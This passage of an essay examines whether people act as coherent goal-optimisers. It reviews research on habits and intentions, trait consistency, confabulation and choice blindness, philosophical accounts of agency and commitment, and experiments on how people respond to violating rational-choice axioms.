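One of the universities involved headed its press release *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025). But according to the same press release, 46% of all the actions were both started by habit and intended. With the further figures in the Silicon Canals article, the actions divide roughly as follows:

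| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| Started by habit | 46% | 17–19% |
| Not started by habit | 30% | 5–7% |

So when habit started an action, the person had usually intended to do it. A likely reason, given in CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals*, is that people form most habits by repeating something they meant to do. A man who decides to eat oats instead of cereal has to remember the decision for the first few mornings, but after that he reaches for the oats without thinking.

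If people mostly acted without a prior reason, we would expect many more actions in the right-hand column. But the participants may have overestimated how often they acted on a plan or goal. People often don't know what caused their behaviour, and someone asked whether she had "a plan or a goal" to act might recall a general aim that she wasn't thinking of when she began. The participants were also volunteers, who tend to be more conscientious than other people.

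Even an accurate report of an intention would not show that the intention caused the behaviour. Ana's habit of sitting down at her desk at nine serves her goal of finishing the book, and on most mornings she doesn't need to think about the goal. As with a rule, we can distinguish a habit like this from goal-optimisation only when circumstances change, such as when her publisher cancels the book. A survey of an ordinary week will include few such changes, so it can show that habits and intentions agree but not which people would follow if the two conflicted.

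The finding that 76% of actions were intended is consistent with Sheeran and Webb's conclusion that people carry out only half of their intentions, because the first figure is a share of actions and the second is a share of intentions. Suppose Ana intends to write, cook dinner, go to the gym and ring her mother, but only writes and cooks. She has carried out half of her intentions, yet whenever a researcher prompts her, she is doing something she intended.

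In *Do habits always override intentions?* (2015), participants recorded how often they ate 21 kinds of snack over two weeks. Those with stronger snacking habits ate more, and those who intended to avoid snacks ate less. A strong habit did not detectably weaken the influence of an intention. The two-week totals can't show whether a person followed habit or intention on any particular occasion.

### Person and situation

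In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in classroom tests, party games, homework and other settings. Few children were honest or dishonest throughout. A child who copied from an answer key might play fairly in an athletic contest, and the average correlation between honesty tests was only about 0.23. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was largely a set of specific habits tied to specific situations, rather than a single trait that a child had more or less of.

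Walter Mischel extended the argument to personality in general in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He reviewed decades of research and found that people's behaviour in one situation rarely correlates above about 0.3 with their behaviour in a different one. A colleague's punctuality at meetings, for example, is a weak guide to whether he returns library books on time. Mischel argued that psychologists, like everyone else, overestimate how consistently people behave. His book began the person–situation debate in psychology.

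Defenders of stable traits replied that a single action is a poor measure of anyone, just as a single question is a poor measure of what a student knows. Averages over many occasions should be more consistent, because accidents of the particular day cancel out. If any two occasions correlate at *r*, and the occasions are otherwise comparable, then the average over *k* occasions correlates with the average over another *k* at

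R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With Hartshorne and May's average correlation of 0.23 between single tests, and nine tests in each set, the correlation R between total scores on the two sets is 2.07 / 2.84, or about 0.73. Most of the children who cheated more than others in the first nine tests would also cheat more than others in the next nine.

In a 2001 study, William Fleeson asked students to report several times a day, for two or three weeks, how they were acting at the time, for instance how talkative or hard-working they were being. Within a fortnight, a typical student's behaviour covered most of the range from withdrawn to outgoing. But each student's average hardly changed from one part of the study to another, and the averages differed reliably between students.

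Averages are much less useful for predicting a single action. On the same assumptions, even if we knew a child's average honesty perfectly, it would correlate with her behaviour in one test at only 0.48 (the square root of 0.23) and would account for less than a quarter of the variation among children. A trait therefore predicts little about what someone will do on one occasion, as Mischel argued, but a lot about how they will behave over a month, as Fleeson argued.

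The other three-quarters can't all be credited to the power of situations, because some of it is chance and some arises because the same situation affects people differently. One child may cheat only when the teacher leaves the room, and another only when her friends are cheating. In later work with Yuichi Shoda, Mischel argued that these "if this, then that" patterns are a stable part of personality.

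Behaviour that varies with the situation can also be coherent. A girl who wants good marks but dreads being caught will copy from an answer key only when nobody is looking, and a single ranking of outcomes explains this. Giving more to their parents than to strangers did not make the people in Oxford inconsistent. To show that the situation had led children to act against their plans, Hartshorne and May would have needed to know which children had resolved not to cheat.

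A person's average behaviour can be stable even if they often break their plans. If a man intends to stick to his diet every evening but breaks it on ten evenings every month, his doctor can predict how many times he will break it next month, even though the man fails to do what he intended about a third of the time.

Hofmann and colleagues' study of desires does include people's goals. It suggests that personality had more influence on how strong people's desires were and how much those desires conflicted with their goals. For example, people whom a questionnaire identified as more strongly drawn to rewards had stronger desires. Circumstances had relatively more influence on whether people resisted their desires and whether they acted on them. These circumstances included drinking alcohol, being with other people and, in particular, being near someone who was already doing what they wanted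 to do. If Ana is like the people in the study, her personality has more influence on how much she wants to read her messages, while the colleague at the next desk has more influence on whether she picks up the phone.

### How much of "compelled in the moment" survives

The commenter was largely right that the immediate situation affects what people do. People can act differently depending on what is within reach, who else is in the room and how recently they have eaten, even if they would still say they want the same things. A fixed goal can't easily explain why about 70 people who had planned to eat fruit took something else when it was offered.

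The evidence supports the word "compelled" much less. When people tried to resist a desire, they usually succeeded, even if they had rated it irresistible, and the experiments on intentions show that what people resolve in advance affects what they do later. If the commenter answered that these people felt compelled to resist, the claim would again be consistent with any behaviour.

*Do habits always override intentions?* cites a more careful version of this claim from psychology, West and Brown's theory that people always do what they most want or need to do at that moment. What they do depends on the balance between forces that push them towards an action and forces that hold them back. On this theory, a plan made at nine affects what Ana does at twenty past only if she remembers it and the memory makes her want to keep writing or uneasy about stopping.

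On this account, the commenter is right that everything happens in the moment, but people can still sometimes be coherent, because a plan can be one of the influences competing in that moment. How consistent Ana is over time then depends on how often her plan comes to mind when she needs it and on what it competes with. She is likely to keep more of her plans when she is rested, when she has recently thought about why the book matters to her, and when the phone is in the kitchen.

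This theory would rule nothing out either if an observer inferred Ana's strongest desire from her actions. Testing it would require measuring the strength of her desire and of her intention before she acts. Hofmann and colleagues tried to do this by asking people to rate their desires. In their data, the strength of a desire affected what people did only when they were trying to resist it, so a theory that people always act on their strongest desire would have to explain why strength made no difference otherwise. Lack of opportunity could be part of the explanation, because a person may badly want to sleep during a meeting but have nowhere to lie down.

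## Whether stable motives lie behind what people do

Hofmann and colleagues measured the strength of people's desires by asking them, which assumes that the desires existed before the question. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist at Warwick Business School, rejects that assumption in *The Mind is Flat* (2018). He argues that people make up their beliefs, motives and reasons as they go along, and that there is no hidden store of them for a psychologist to discover. But he also argues that these improvisations are mostly coherent, which the LessWrong commenter denied.

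### From sparse perception to a flat mind

Chater begins with eyesight because he regards all thought as an extension of perception. Collins's (2019) review of his book, *Nick Chater's The Mind is Flat*, describes one of his main examples. A computer tracks a reader's eyes and replaces every letter on the page with an x, except for a small window around the point she is looking at. The window can shrink to 10 or 15 characters before she notices that she isn't looking at a full page of text. Chater thinks this is because whenever she wonders about another part of the page, she looks there and finds the answer so quickly that she seems to have known it already.

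Chater finds the same illusion in imagination. Someone who pictures a tiger may feel that the image is complete, but she has to make up an answer if asked which way the stripes run on its legs. He says feelings also depend on interpretation. In one experiment, people given adrenaline became more euphoric than others around a manic actor, and more irritated around an angry one.

Readers of *Anna Karenina* can say whether Anna expected to die when she jumped under the train, and whether she thought her son would be better off. Their answers can't be reports of her thoughts, because she is fictional and had none beyond what Tolstoy wrote. If Anna had been real and had survived, she could have answered the same questions just as fluently. Chater suggests that, like the readers, she would have been interpreting her behaviour afterwards.

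Put briefly, the argument runs:

1. People feel that they see a whole detailed scene, but they take in a fragment at a time and get the rest when they need it.
2. They feel that they have detailed mental images and definite emotions, but they construct these when they need them too.
3. They explain their actions fluently even when their explanations cannot be right.
4. So their explanations are inventions, and there are no stored beliefs or motives behind what they do.

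Experiments can support the first three steps. The fourth goes further, because a person could invent explanations and still have motives she doesn't mention.

### Staying in character

Chater argues that a mind that improvises, without stored motives, still works to make its thoughts and actions as coherent as possible. He compares it to a judge who decides each new case by consulting, and sometimes reinterpreting, earlier ones. The mind's earlier cases are the memory traces of past thoughts and actions. For example, he thinks chess grandmasters win mainly because they can connect the position on the board with a great many positions they remember, not because they calculate further ahead.

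In an article from Warwick Business School, Chater compares personality to a style of playing the saxophone. A player develops a style by playing, rather than having a true one beforehand, and would have developed a different style with different pieces and partners.

On this account, Ana sits down at nine because she wrote yesterday, has told her editor to expect a draft and thinks of herself as a writer, not because she has consulted a stored goal of finishing her book. Her coherence is real, but she has to renew it each time she acts. That puts Chater close to the participant in the LessWrong exchange who said coherence takes continuous work, and far from the one who said there is none.

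This kind of coherence also does not require a single goal. A court can follow its own precedents for a century even though contract law and divorce law serve no common purpose.

### The reasons people give for their choices

Much of the case for step 3 goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They set up a table in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

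Suppose a shopper says she chose a pair of stockings because it was the brightest. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, a philosophical paper on invented explanations, describes three ways this could have happened. The pair's position may have made it look brighter to her, so that she is right about her reason even though the pair wasn't actually brighter. She may have heard "why?" as a request to justify her choice, and offered a good reason for choosing stockings in general. Or the pair's position may have led her to choose it, and she then made up a cause. Bortolotti thinks this last account is the most plausible, but the experiment can't rule out the others.

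Another experiment suggests where invented reasons come from. Nisbett and Bellows gave women a long file on a job applicant and varied five facts in it, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how much each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how much such facts would affect their own ratings.

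| Rating | Correlation between the women's reports and the facts' real effects |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 |

The outsiders' guesses were about as accurate as the women's reports in every case, and reached 0.98 for intelligence. The two groups also agreed closely with each other, even where both were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the women had applied common theories about what influences people rather than observing their own thinking, and that those theories happened to be right about intelligence.

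Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. They also proposed testing self-knowledge more strictly, by checking whether people can explain their choices better than an informed observer can.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, applied this test in studies with 1,144 people in total. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or pairs of films, that differed in nine features, such as size and traffic noise for the homes. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers worked out which weights best explained the choices and compared them with the reports. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. A group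 of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

The participants also did better than observers who saw all their choices and were paid more for accurate answers. So they were not simply applying common theories or inferring their answers from their own behaviour. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded.

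Both sets of results can be right. Morris and colleagues told people to pay attention to how they chose, and asked about features that anyone would consider when renting a home. Nisbett and Wilson looked at influences that few people would suspect, such as an item's position on a table. People may know which considerations they weighed and still miss other influences on their choice.

The later results contradict Chater's claim that people's stories about their motives are fabrications "from start to finish". They are weaker evidence against his view that people have no stored preferences. A participant could have decided during the first few choices that kitchens mattered most and kept to that decision for the other ninety or so. She would report her weights accurately even though she had only just invented them.

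### Defending a choice they did not make

People sometimes explain choices they never made. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Swaps between faces that looked very different were no easier to detect. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

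Independent raters found people's explanations of the swapped photographs just as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations of real choices. Some explanations cited features that only the wrong face had. For example, one person who had picked a blonde woman said she liked the dark hair in the swapped photograph. But other explanations fitted only the original choice. One person holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her for her smile. At least some people therefore still had access to something about their real choice.

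The effect extends beyond photographs to food, drink and political opinions. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps when tested with jam and tea. Even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit, shoppers missed at least half. Collins describes a Swedish experiment in which researchers secretly altered voters' answers to a political questionnaire. Just under a quarter of the voters spotted and corrected the changes, and most were happy to explain opinions they had not expressed.

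Failing to notice a swap does not prove that a person had no preference. She may have preferred the face she chose and then forgotten it, since little depended on her choice. Johansson and colleagues say their experiment does not establish what causes the effect.

A follow-up is more useful because a stored ranking and a memory of past choices predict different results. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2014), which Chater co-wrote, tested whether the swaps affect later choices. If people have a stored ranking of the faces, they should return to their original choice when they see the pair again. The swap should mislead them if they go by what they remember choosing. According to Collins, people who had defended the face they rejected tended to choose it the next time.

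This is good evidence for Chater's comparison with a judge, at least for choices that matter little. It also resembles the noise experiments of Ariely and colleagues, in which an arbitrary first price influenced all the later ones. But a preference between two strangers' faces is probably weak. It would be much harder to persuade someone who gave up meat twenty years ago that she had just ordered steak.

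### Explanations after split-brain surgery

The most famous invented explanations come from people treated for severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner et al., 2014) describes the best-known case. Researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech and right hand, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, which controlled his left hand. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". In another experiment, researchers instructed a patient's right hemisphere to stand. He stood up and said he was thirsty and wanted a drink.

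Later research has complicated this picture. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Split-Brain* that most of the findings come from a few patients, who differ in what surgeons cut and in what they can do. Many of these patients can say where a flash appeared anywhere in their field of view, and can respond to it with either hand. When earlier patients said they had seen nothing on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify what they saw. If so, the speaking hemisphere may have more information about the other side than the classic account assumes.

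The basic disconnection is real in at least some patients, though. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three new patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. These patients showed the classic failures to pass information between the hemispheres. A fourth patient, who had kept about a centimetre of the corpus callosum, showed none. The researchers did not ask the patients to explain their actions, so the results neither support nor undermine the older reports of invented reasons.

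Even if those reports are entirely accurate, they do not support step 4 of Chater's argument. The patient's left hand chose the shovel because it went with the snow, which was a good reason. The researchers could tell that his explanation was wrong only because they knew the real reason. So his behaviour had an intelligible cause that he could not report.

### From wrong explanations to no motives

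The rest of the evidence has the same gap. A wrong explanation shows that someone has poor access to the causes of her behaviour, but those causes may still be stable. A man may say he always sits near the door because he likes the light there, when the real reason is that he has been afraid of being trapped since childhood. His fear still makes his choice of seat predictable. Bortolotti also points out that people who invent explanations usually know what they chose and what their attitudes are, but lack information about how those choices and attitudes came about.

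Collins calls *The Mind is Flat* a great book but rejects its central claim. He argues that Chater gathered evidence that people are easily influenced but did little to look for anything stable. Patience, political views and attitudes to risk are all partly heritable, and identical twins resemble each other in these traits even when raised apart. Such twins have different pasts to draw on, so precedent can't fully explain the resemblance.

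Chater allows for some biological influence. In the Warwick article, he says that his football style might lack explosive pace because he is a slow runner, which might be partly genetic, but that his past behaviour is the main influence on what he does now. So he accepts that some stable causes of behaviour do not come from precedent. But heritability does not show that people are goal-optimisers. Genes might make someone cautious by giving her a nervous temperament, without giving her any goal that her caution serves.

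Some of Chater's evidence is also weak. He cites a study in which a small American flag in the corner of an online survey changed people's political attitudes for eight months. Collins notes that the Many Labs project, which had confirmed the framing effect in the disease problem, found no immediate effect of the flag. Collins adds that an experiment by Eldar Shafir, described in the same part of the book, also failed to replicate.

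Chater's claim about risk is easier to defend, but only in part. He says better measurement will never reveal how a person really wants to balance risk and reward, because there is nothing to measure. Slovic and Oprea did both find that people's answers change with the method of asking. But in the study of mental fatigue, rested people's attitudes to risky gains hardly changed between two measurements. A lasting tendency that each method brings out differently would explain both findings.

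The neuroscientist Tristan Bekinschtein (2018), another reviewer of *The Mind Is Flat*, makes a related objection. He argues that if a person's decisions are systematic, something must be biasing them, and that it could be desires stored as memories. Chater could accept most of this, since he also thinks that memories guide decisions. They would then disagree only about whether to call those memories desires.

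Blackmore and Troscianko (2019), in *Out with folk psychology, in with what?*, welcome Chater's attack on everyday ideas about the mind, but complain that the mental depths he rejects "creep right back in". By the end of his book, Chater compares thoughts to drops of water that deepen the channels they flow through. A deep enough channel functions much like a stored motive, because it makes some actions more likely than others for years.

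The comparison with a judge is also hard to test. Suppose Ana's publisher cancels her book. She might keep writing, as she has done in the mornings for the past year, or stop, as she did with her last two projects when the money ran out. Either could count as following precedent, and most choices are like this. Chater's theory therefore makes a definite prediction only if we can say in advance which precedent will come to mind, as the experimenters could when they planted a false one.

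Invented explanations might even make people more coherent. The abstract of a talk by Chater, published by the University of Nottingham, suggests that the illusion of deep motives helps people rein in behaviour that would otherwise be more capricious. Bortolotti similarly argues that explaining their choices helps people see themselves as competent and largely coherent, and cites psychological evidence that people who see themselves this way pursue their goals more effectively. If Ana tells a friend that she writes every morning because the book matters to her, she may be wrong about why she has been writing but still find it harder to skip tomorrow.

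### Coherence as a condition of having beliefs

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett argued that we can attribute beliefs and desires to a person only if we find much of what that person does coherent.

In his essay *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson considered how we could understand a speaker of an unknown language. Suppose a woman looks out at the rain, says something and picks up an umbrella. We can take her words to mean "it's raining" only if we assume that she believes it is raining, because if she might believe anything, her words might mean anything. We also have to assume that she wants to stay dry, thinks umbrellas help and acts accordingly. Davidson concluded that if we could find no largely consistent pattern in what a creature said and did, we would have no reason to think that it had beliefs. We can recognise a mistake or a lapse only when most of what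 the creature says and does makes sense.

Dennett turned a similar idea into a method of prediction, which he called the intentional stance. We work out what a creature ought to believe, given what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then we predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. *True Believers* (1981) argues that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires in the full sense.

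However, the method has to improve our predictions. Dennett joked that we could describe a lectern as believing it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, but we already knew that it would stay put. Similarly, giving a utility function to the creature that only twitches does not help us predict its next twitch.

This argument is a serious problem for the claim that people are never coherent. The LessWrong commenter said that people do not act to advance their stated goals. To know that Ana's stated goal is to finish a book, we have to understand her words and assume that she knows what a book is and believes hers is unfinished. To say that she picked up her phone to read her messages, we have to assume that she thinks they are on it. If she had no coherence at all, nothing she did would count as having a plan, so she could not abandon one.

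Chater can avoid the problem by accepting that nobody has beliefs or desires, and he comes close to saying so. He could also point out that readers find Anna Karenina coherent although she has no mind. But interpreting living people helps us predict what they will do next, while interpreting Anna does not, because the novel is finished. In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran pooled, changing people's intentions also changed their behaviour.

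Dennett's view does not require an inner store of beliefs, either. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he compared beliefs to a pattern in a picture with some of its dots out of place. The pattern is real, even though two people might describe it differently. By that standard, a mind that improvises but stays in character has beliefs and desires because its behaviour forms such a pattern. The coherence that Chater describes is therefore enough, on Dennett's view, for people to have the motives that Chater denies.

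None of this requires people to be goal-optimisers. Davidson's and Dennett's accounts require much of a person's behaviour to make sense, but not all of it to fit one ranking. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that an agent must draw some of the conclusions that follow from its beliefs, but need not draw them all. We can understand Ana's circular preferences about coffee because we know what she thinks about sugar and what she can taste. We can also make sense of her novel, her choir and her feud one at a time.

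This argument requires only a little consistency over time. At nine we can interpret Ana as wanting to write, and at twenty past as wanting to read her messages. But if her desires changed every second, we could not identify any of them, because reaching for a phone, unlocking it and opening a conversation reveal a desire only when they occur together. She must therefore stay coherent for at least as long as an ordinary action takes. Experiments like the one with snacks in Amsterdam can test whether her coherence lasts until noon.

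## How people make their choices and plans more consistent

Ana wants to write at nine, but to keep writing until noon she needs something that outlasts that desire. Several philosophers have argued that people supply this themselves by working on their own desires. On their view, people have to keep working to stay coherent, and we would expect those who stop to become less so.

### Taking sides among one's own desires

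In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt calls a creature a "wanton" if it has desires but does not care which of them it acts on. A wanton may still reason well about how to get what it wants. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who both crave the drug and also want to refrain from taking it. One wants to act on the desire to refrain and feels defeated when the craving wins. The other does not care which desire wins and acts on whichever is stronger. Only the first addict has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a desire about which desire to act on.

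The LessWrong commenter who said that people do what they are compelled to do in the moment was in effect describing wantons. Ana's annoyance with herself at ten o'clock suggests that she isn't one. But siding against a desire only gives a person a standard, and doesn't ensure that they meet it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict sides against his craving and still takes the drug.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about desires is just another desire, and that someone could be a wanton about those too, not caring which of them wins. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. This answer makes coherence depend on an act of commitment, but doesn't explain what sustains the commitment afterwards.

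Christine Korsgaard argues in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that people have to commit themselves to principles, because without that commitment there is no self to be committed. She describes a student, Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, then sees a book in a shop window and goes in. Before he finds the book, he meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer, in too much pain to study. Each step makes sense to Jeremy when he takes it, but he does not study, get much of a walk, buy the book or drink the beer.

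Suppose Jeremy treats each decision as settling only what to do at that instant. Korsgaard argues that we then can't distinguish Jeremy making a decision from one of his impulses happening to prevail. To act, rather than just have one impulse after another, he has to choose on a principle that he takes to cover other occasions too. People therefore make themselves into single agents by choosing in this way, and they have to keep doing it.

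As a description of people, this seems too strong. Jeremy does act several times, and we understand each action. Korsgaard can reply that agency comes in degrees and that Jeremy has little of it, but then her argument describes full agency without establishing how much of it people have. David Enoch raised another difficulty in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Someone might accept that she isn't an agent in Korsgaard's sense and be content to be a "shmagent", who does nearly everything that agents do. She would need some other reason to want the unity that Korsgaard describes.

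### Plans, and rules that a single lapse can break

Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people need to settle some questions in advance because they have limited time to think and their projects depend on one another. Once Ana has planned to write until noon, she turns down a friend's invitation for eleven without weighing it, and she starts working out how to carry out the plan, including where to put her phone. At twenty past nine, the plan gives her a reason not to reopen the question, though it doesn't make writing any more attractive.

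Ana may still reconsider her plan when her phone buzzes, and this is the hard case for Bratman. If she now ranks her messages above her draft, it isn't obvious why a plan she made earlier should bind her. In a later essay, Bratman suggested that she should consider how she will feel at the end. If at noon she would be glad to have kept the plan and sorry to have dropped it, she can reasonably keep it, even though she now prefers the phone.

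There is good evidence that deciding in advance what to do in a particular situation helps people reach their goals. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 tests of implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that". Adding such a plan to a goal raised people's success in reaching it by about 0.65 standard deviations. A plan like "if the phone buzzes, I will finish the paragraph" specifies when a writer will need it, which makes the writer more likely to remember it then.

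The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Breakdown of Will* (2001), proposes a mechanism that needs no faculty of commitment at all. He thinks that a person bargains with her own future selves. She can't bind them, but she can treat her choice today as a forecast of what they will do. Take the earlier example of present bias, in which Ana halves the value of future rewards and so prefers 10 today to 15 tomorrow. Now suppose that she will face the same choice on *n* later days, and believes that waiting today raises the probability of waiting on each of them by *q*. Seen from today, each later choice is worth 7.5 to her if she waits and 5 if she gives in. Waiting today costs her 2.5 and gains her 2.5 × *n* × *q*, so she prefers to wait if

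n × q > 1

If she is certain that one lapse means she will always lapse, two later occasions are enough to make her wait. If lapsing today changes her probability of lapsing on each later occasion by only five percentage points, it takes more than twenty later occasions. She is still just as biased towards the present, but more depends on her choice. Ainslie uses a differently shaped discount curve, but adding up a series of choices has the same kind of effect there.

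He calls the resulting policies personal rules. His account explains why people prefer rules with clear boundaries. "No phone before noon" works better than "not too much phone" because Ana can tell when she has broken it. It also explains why a rule can collapse after one failure. A lapse makes her less confident that she will keep the rule tomorrow, so she has less to lose by lapsing again. To protect the rule, she may decide that the lapse didn't count because it was her birthday or her editor might have written. Or she may become so afraid of setting a precedent that she won't answer the phone when her mother is ill.

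In 2001, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested part of this theory by offering students a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, in money or in pizza. The students chose to wait more often when one decision settled a whole series of such choices than when they decided each one separately. This supports the theory's arithmetic, but it doesn't show how often people link their choices this way on their own.

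Bratman has objected that today's choice can predict later ones without affecting them. If a lapse today is only evidence of what sort of person Ana is, then holding out will not change that, and doing it for that purpose is like avoiding the doctor in order not to be ill. Ainslie's account works only if today's choice affects tomorrow's. It could do so through memory, since Ana will expect more of herself tomorrow if she remembers having held out. The choice-blindness experiments offer some support for this, because people's later choices tended to follow what they believed they had chosen before.

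If coherence takes continuing work, its benefits should fade when the work lapses. Katherine Milkman, Julia Minson and Kevin Volpp found this pattern in *Holding the Hunger Games Hostage at the Gym* (2014). They gave some gym members gripping audiobooks that they could hear only while exercising. At first these members went to the gym 51% more often than a comparison group, but the difference shrank over the following weeks, particularly after Thanksgiving interrupted their routine. Habits are an exception, since they can keep a person consistent after the work of forming them is over.

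### What people do when someone shows them an inconsistency

All these philosophers assume that a person who notices that she has been inconsistent will want to do something about it. The most famous case of someone who did is Leonard Savage, whose axioms of rational choice he himself violated over lunch in Paris in May 1952. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct what happened. The French economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. In Savage's later presentation, each gamble is a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

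| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage first chose Gamble 1, which makes him rich for certain, and Gamble 4, which offers five times as much as Gamble 3 for almost the same chance of winning. Many people choose the same way. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so they are no reason to prefer either one. If he ignores them, the two choices are identical. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, which plays the same role as the independence axiom, anyone who takes Gamble 1 should also take Gamble 3. After comparing the gambles this way, Savage changed his mind about the second pair and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

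Savage could not have used his axiom to work out which choice was the error, because he would have been just as consistent if he had kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. The philosopher John Broome doubts more generally that people can become consistent by reasoning from the belief that rationality requires it. Dietrich and colleagues think Savage's reasoning escapes this doubt, because he changed his preference by finding another way to look at the gambles, not by starting from a belief about what rationality requires.

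Savage's argument for obeying his axiom does not persuade everyone. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 students to make choices that tested the axiom. Each student then read the argument against their own choice, either Allais's defence of breaking the axiom or Savage's case for obeying it. When they chose again, 17 of the 29 chose as Allais had predicted. The group was small and the sums were imaginary, but Humphrey and Kruse later tested 147 people with real payments. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites their result as a confirmation. Of the 60 people who had broken the axiom, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument, while 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it broke it after reading Allais's. The share who broke it was therefore about 41% both before and after.

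More than two in five people changed their position on the axiom, so they were not simply defending their first answers. But the arguments moved people in both directions, so reflection did not make the group as a whole more consistent with expected utility theory.

An experimenter who gives people an argument may also be pressuring them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) instead compared people's choices with rules those people had adopted themselves. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, a set of abstract rules in which coloured circles stood for lotteries. For each rule, people decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Six of the rules were axioms of rational choice, such as transitivity. Another six were their opposites, for example "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". People then made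 33 choices between lotteries selected to tempt them to break the axioms. Whenever their choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted, they saw the two side by side and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of their answers might determine their payment.

On average, about 85% of people adopted each axiom and about 10% adopted each opposite. There were 468 conflicts with the axioms, and people resolved them as follows. (The percentages leave out a few conflicts in which people made some other change.)

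| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| A favourite among three options also wins when one of the others is removed | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Replacing a shared part of two gambles does not matter | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
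| A gamble with better chances of the larger prizes wins | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom by changing only one of the two, they changed the choices about four times in five. When the conflict was with a rule opposite to an axiom, they usually dropped the rule. If they had only been trying to please the experimenters or avoid thinking, they should have treated both kinds of rule alike.

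Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their violations as mistakes, but add that they can't say this of violations in general. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data and narrowed the claim further. The original tests had treated one person's many answers as if they came from different people, and had given more weight to the axioms with more lotteries. After correcting for this, Bayle and colleagues still found that, overall, people repaired more violations of the axioms than of their opposites. But when they tested each axiom separately, the difference was clear only for transitivity and the rule about removing an option. They then tested the rule about removing an option on 451 new participants online. People who had adopted and broken the real rule repaired 21% of their violations, against 7% for people who had adopted and broken its opposite. This confirmed the effect,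 but it was much smaller than in the laboratory.

The other four axioms probably do not all fail for the same reason. Hardly anyone adopted the opposite of the rule about repeating the same choice, so there was almost nothing to compare with its 79%. I doubt that people reject the rule about better chances of larger prizes, since 90% adopted it, more than any other axiom, and breaking it means settling for a worse chance of money. More likely, many could not see how the rule applied to the lotteries in front of them, even with a written explanation. Bayle and colleagues suggest something similar, pointing out that people repaired least where the axiom involves mixing one lottery with another.

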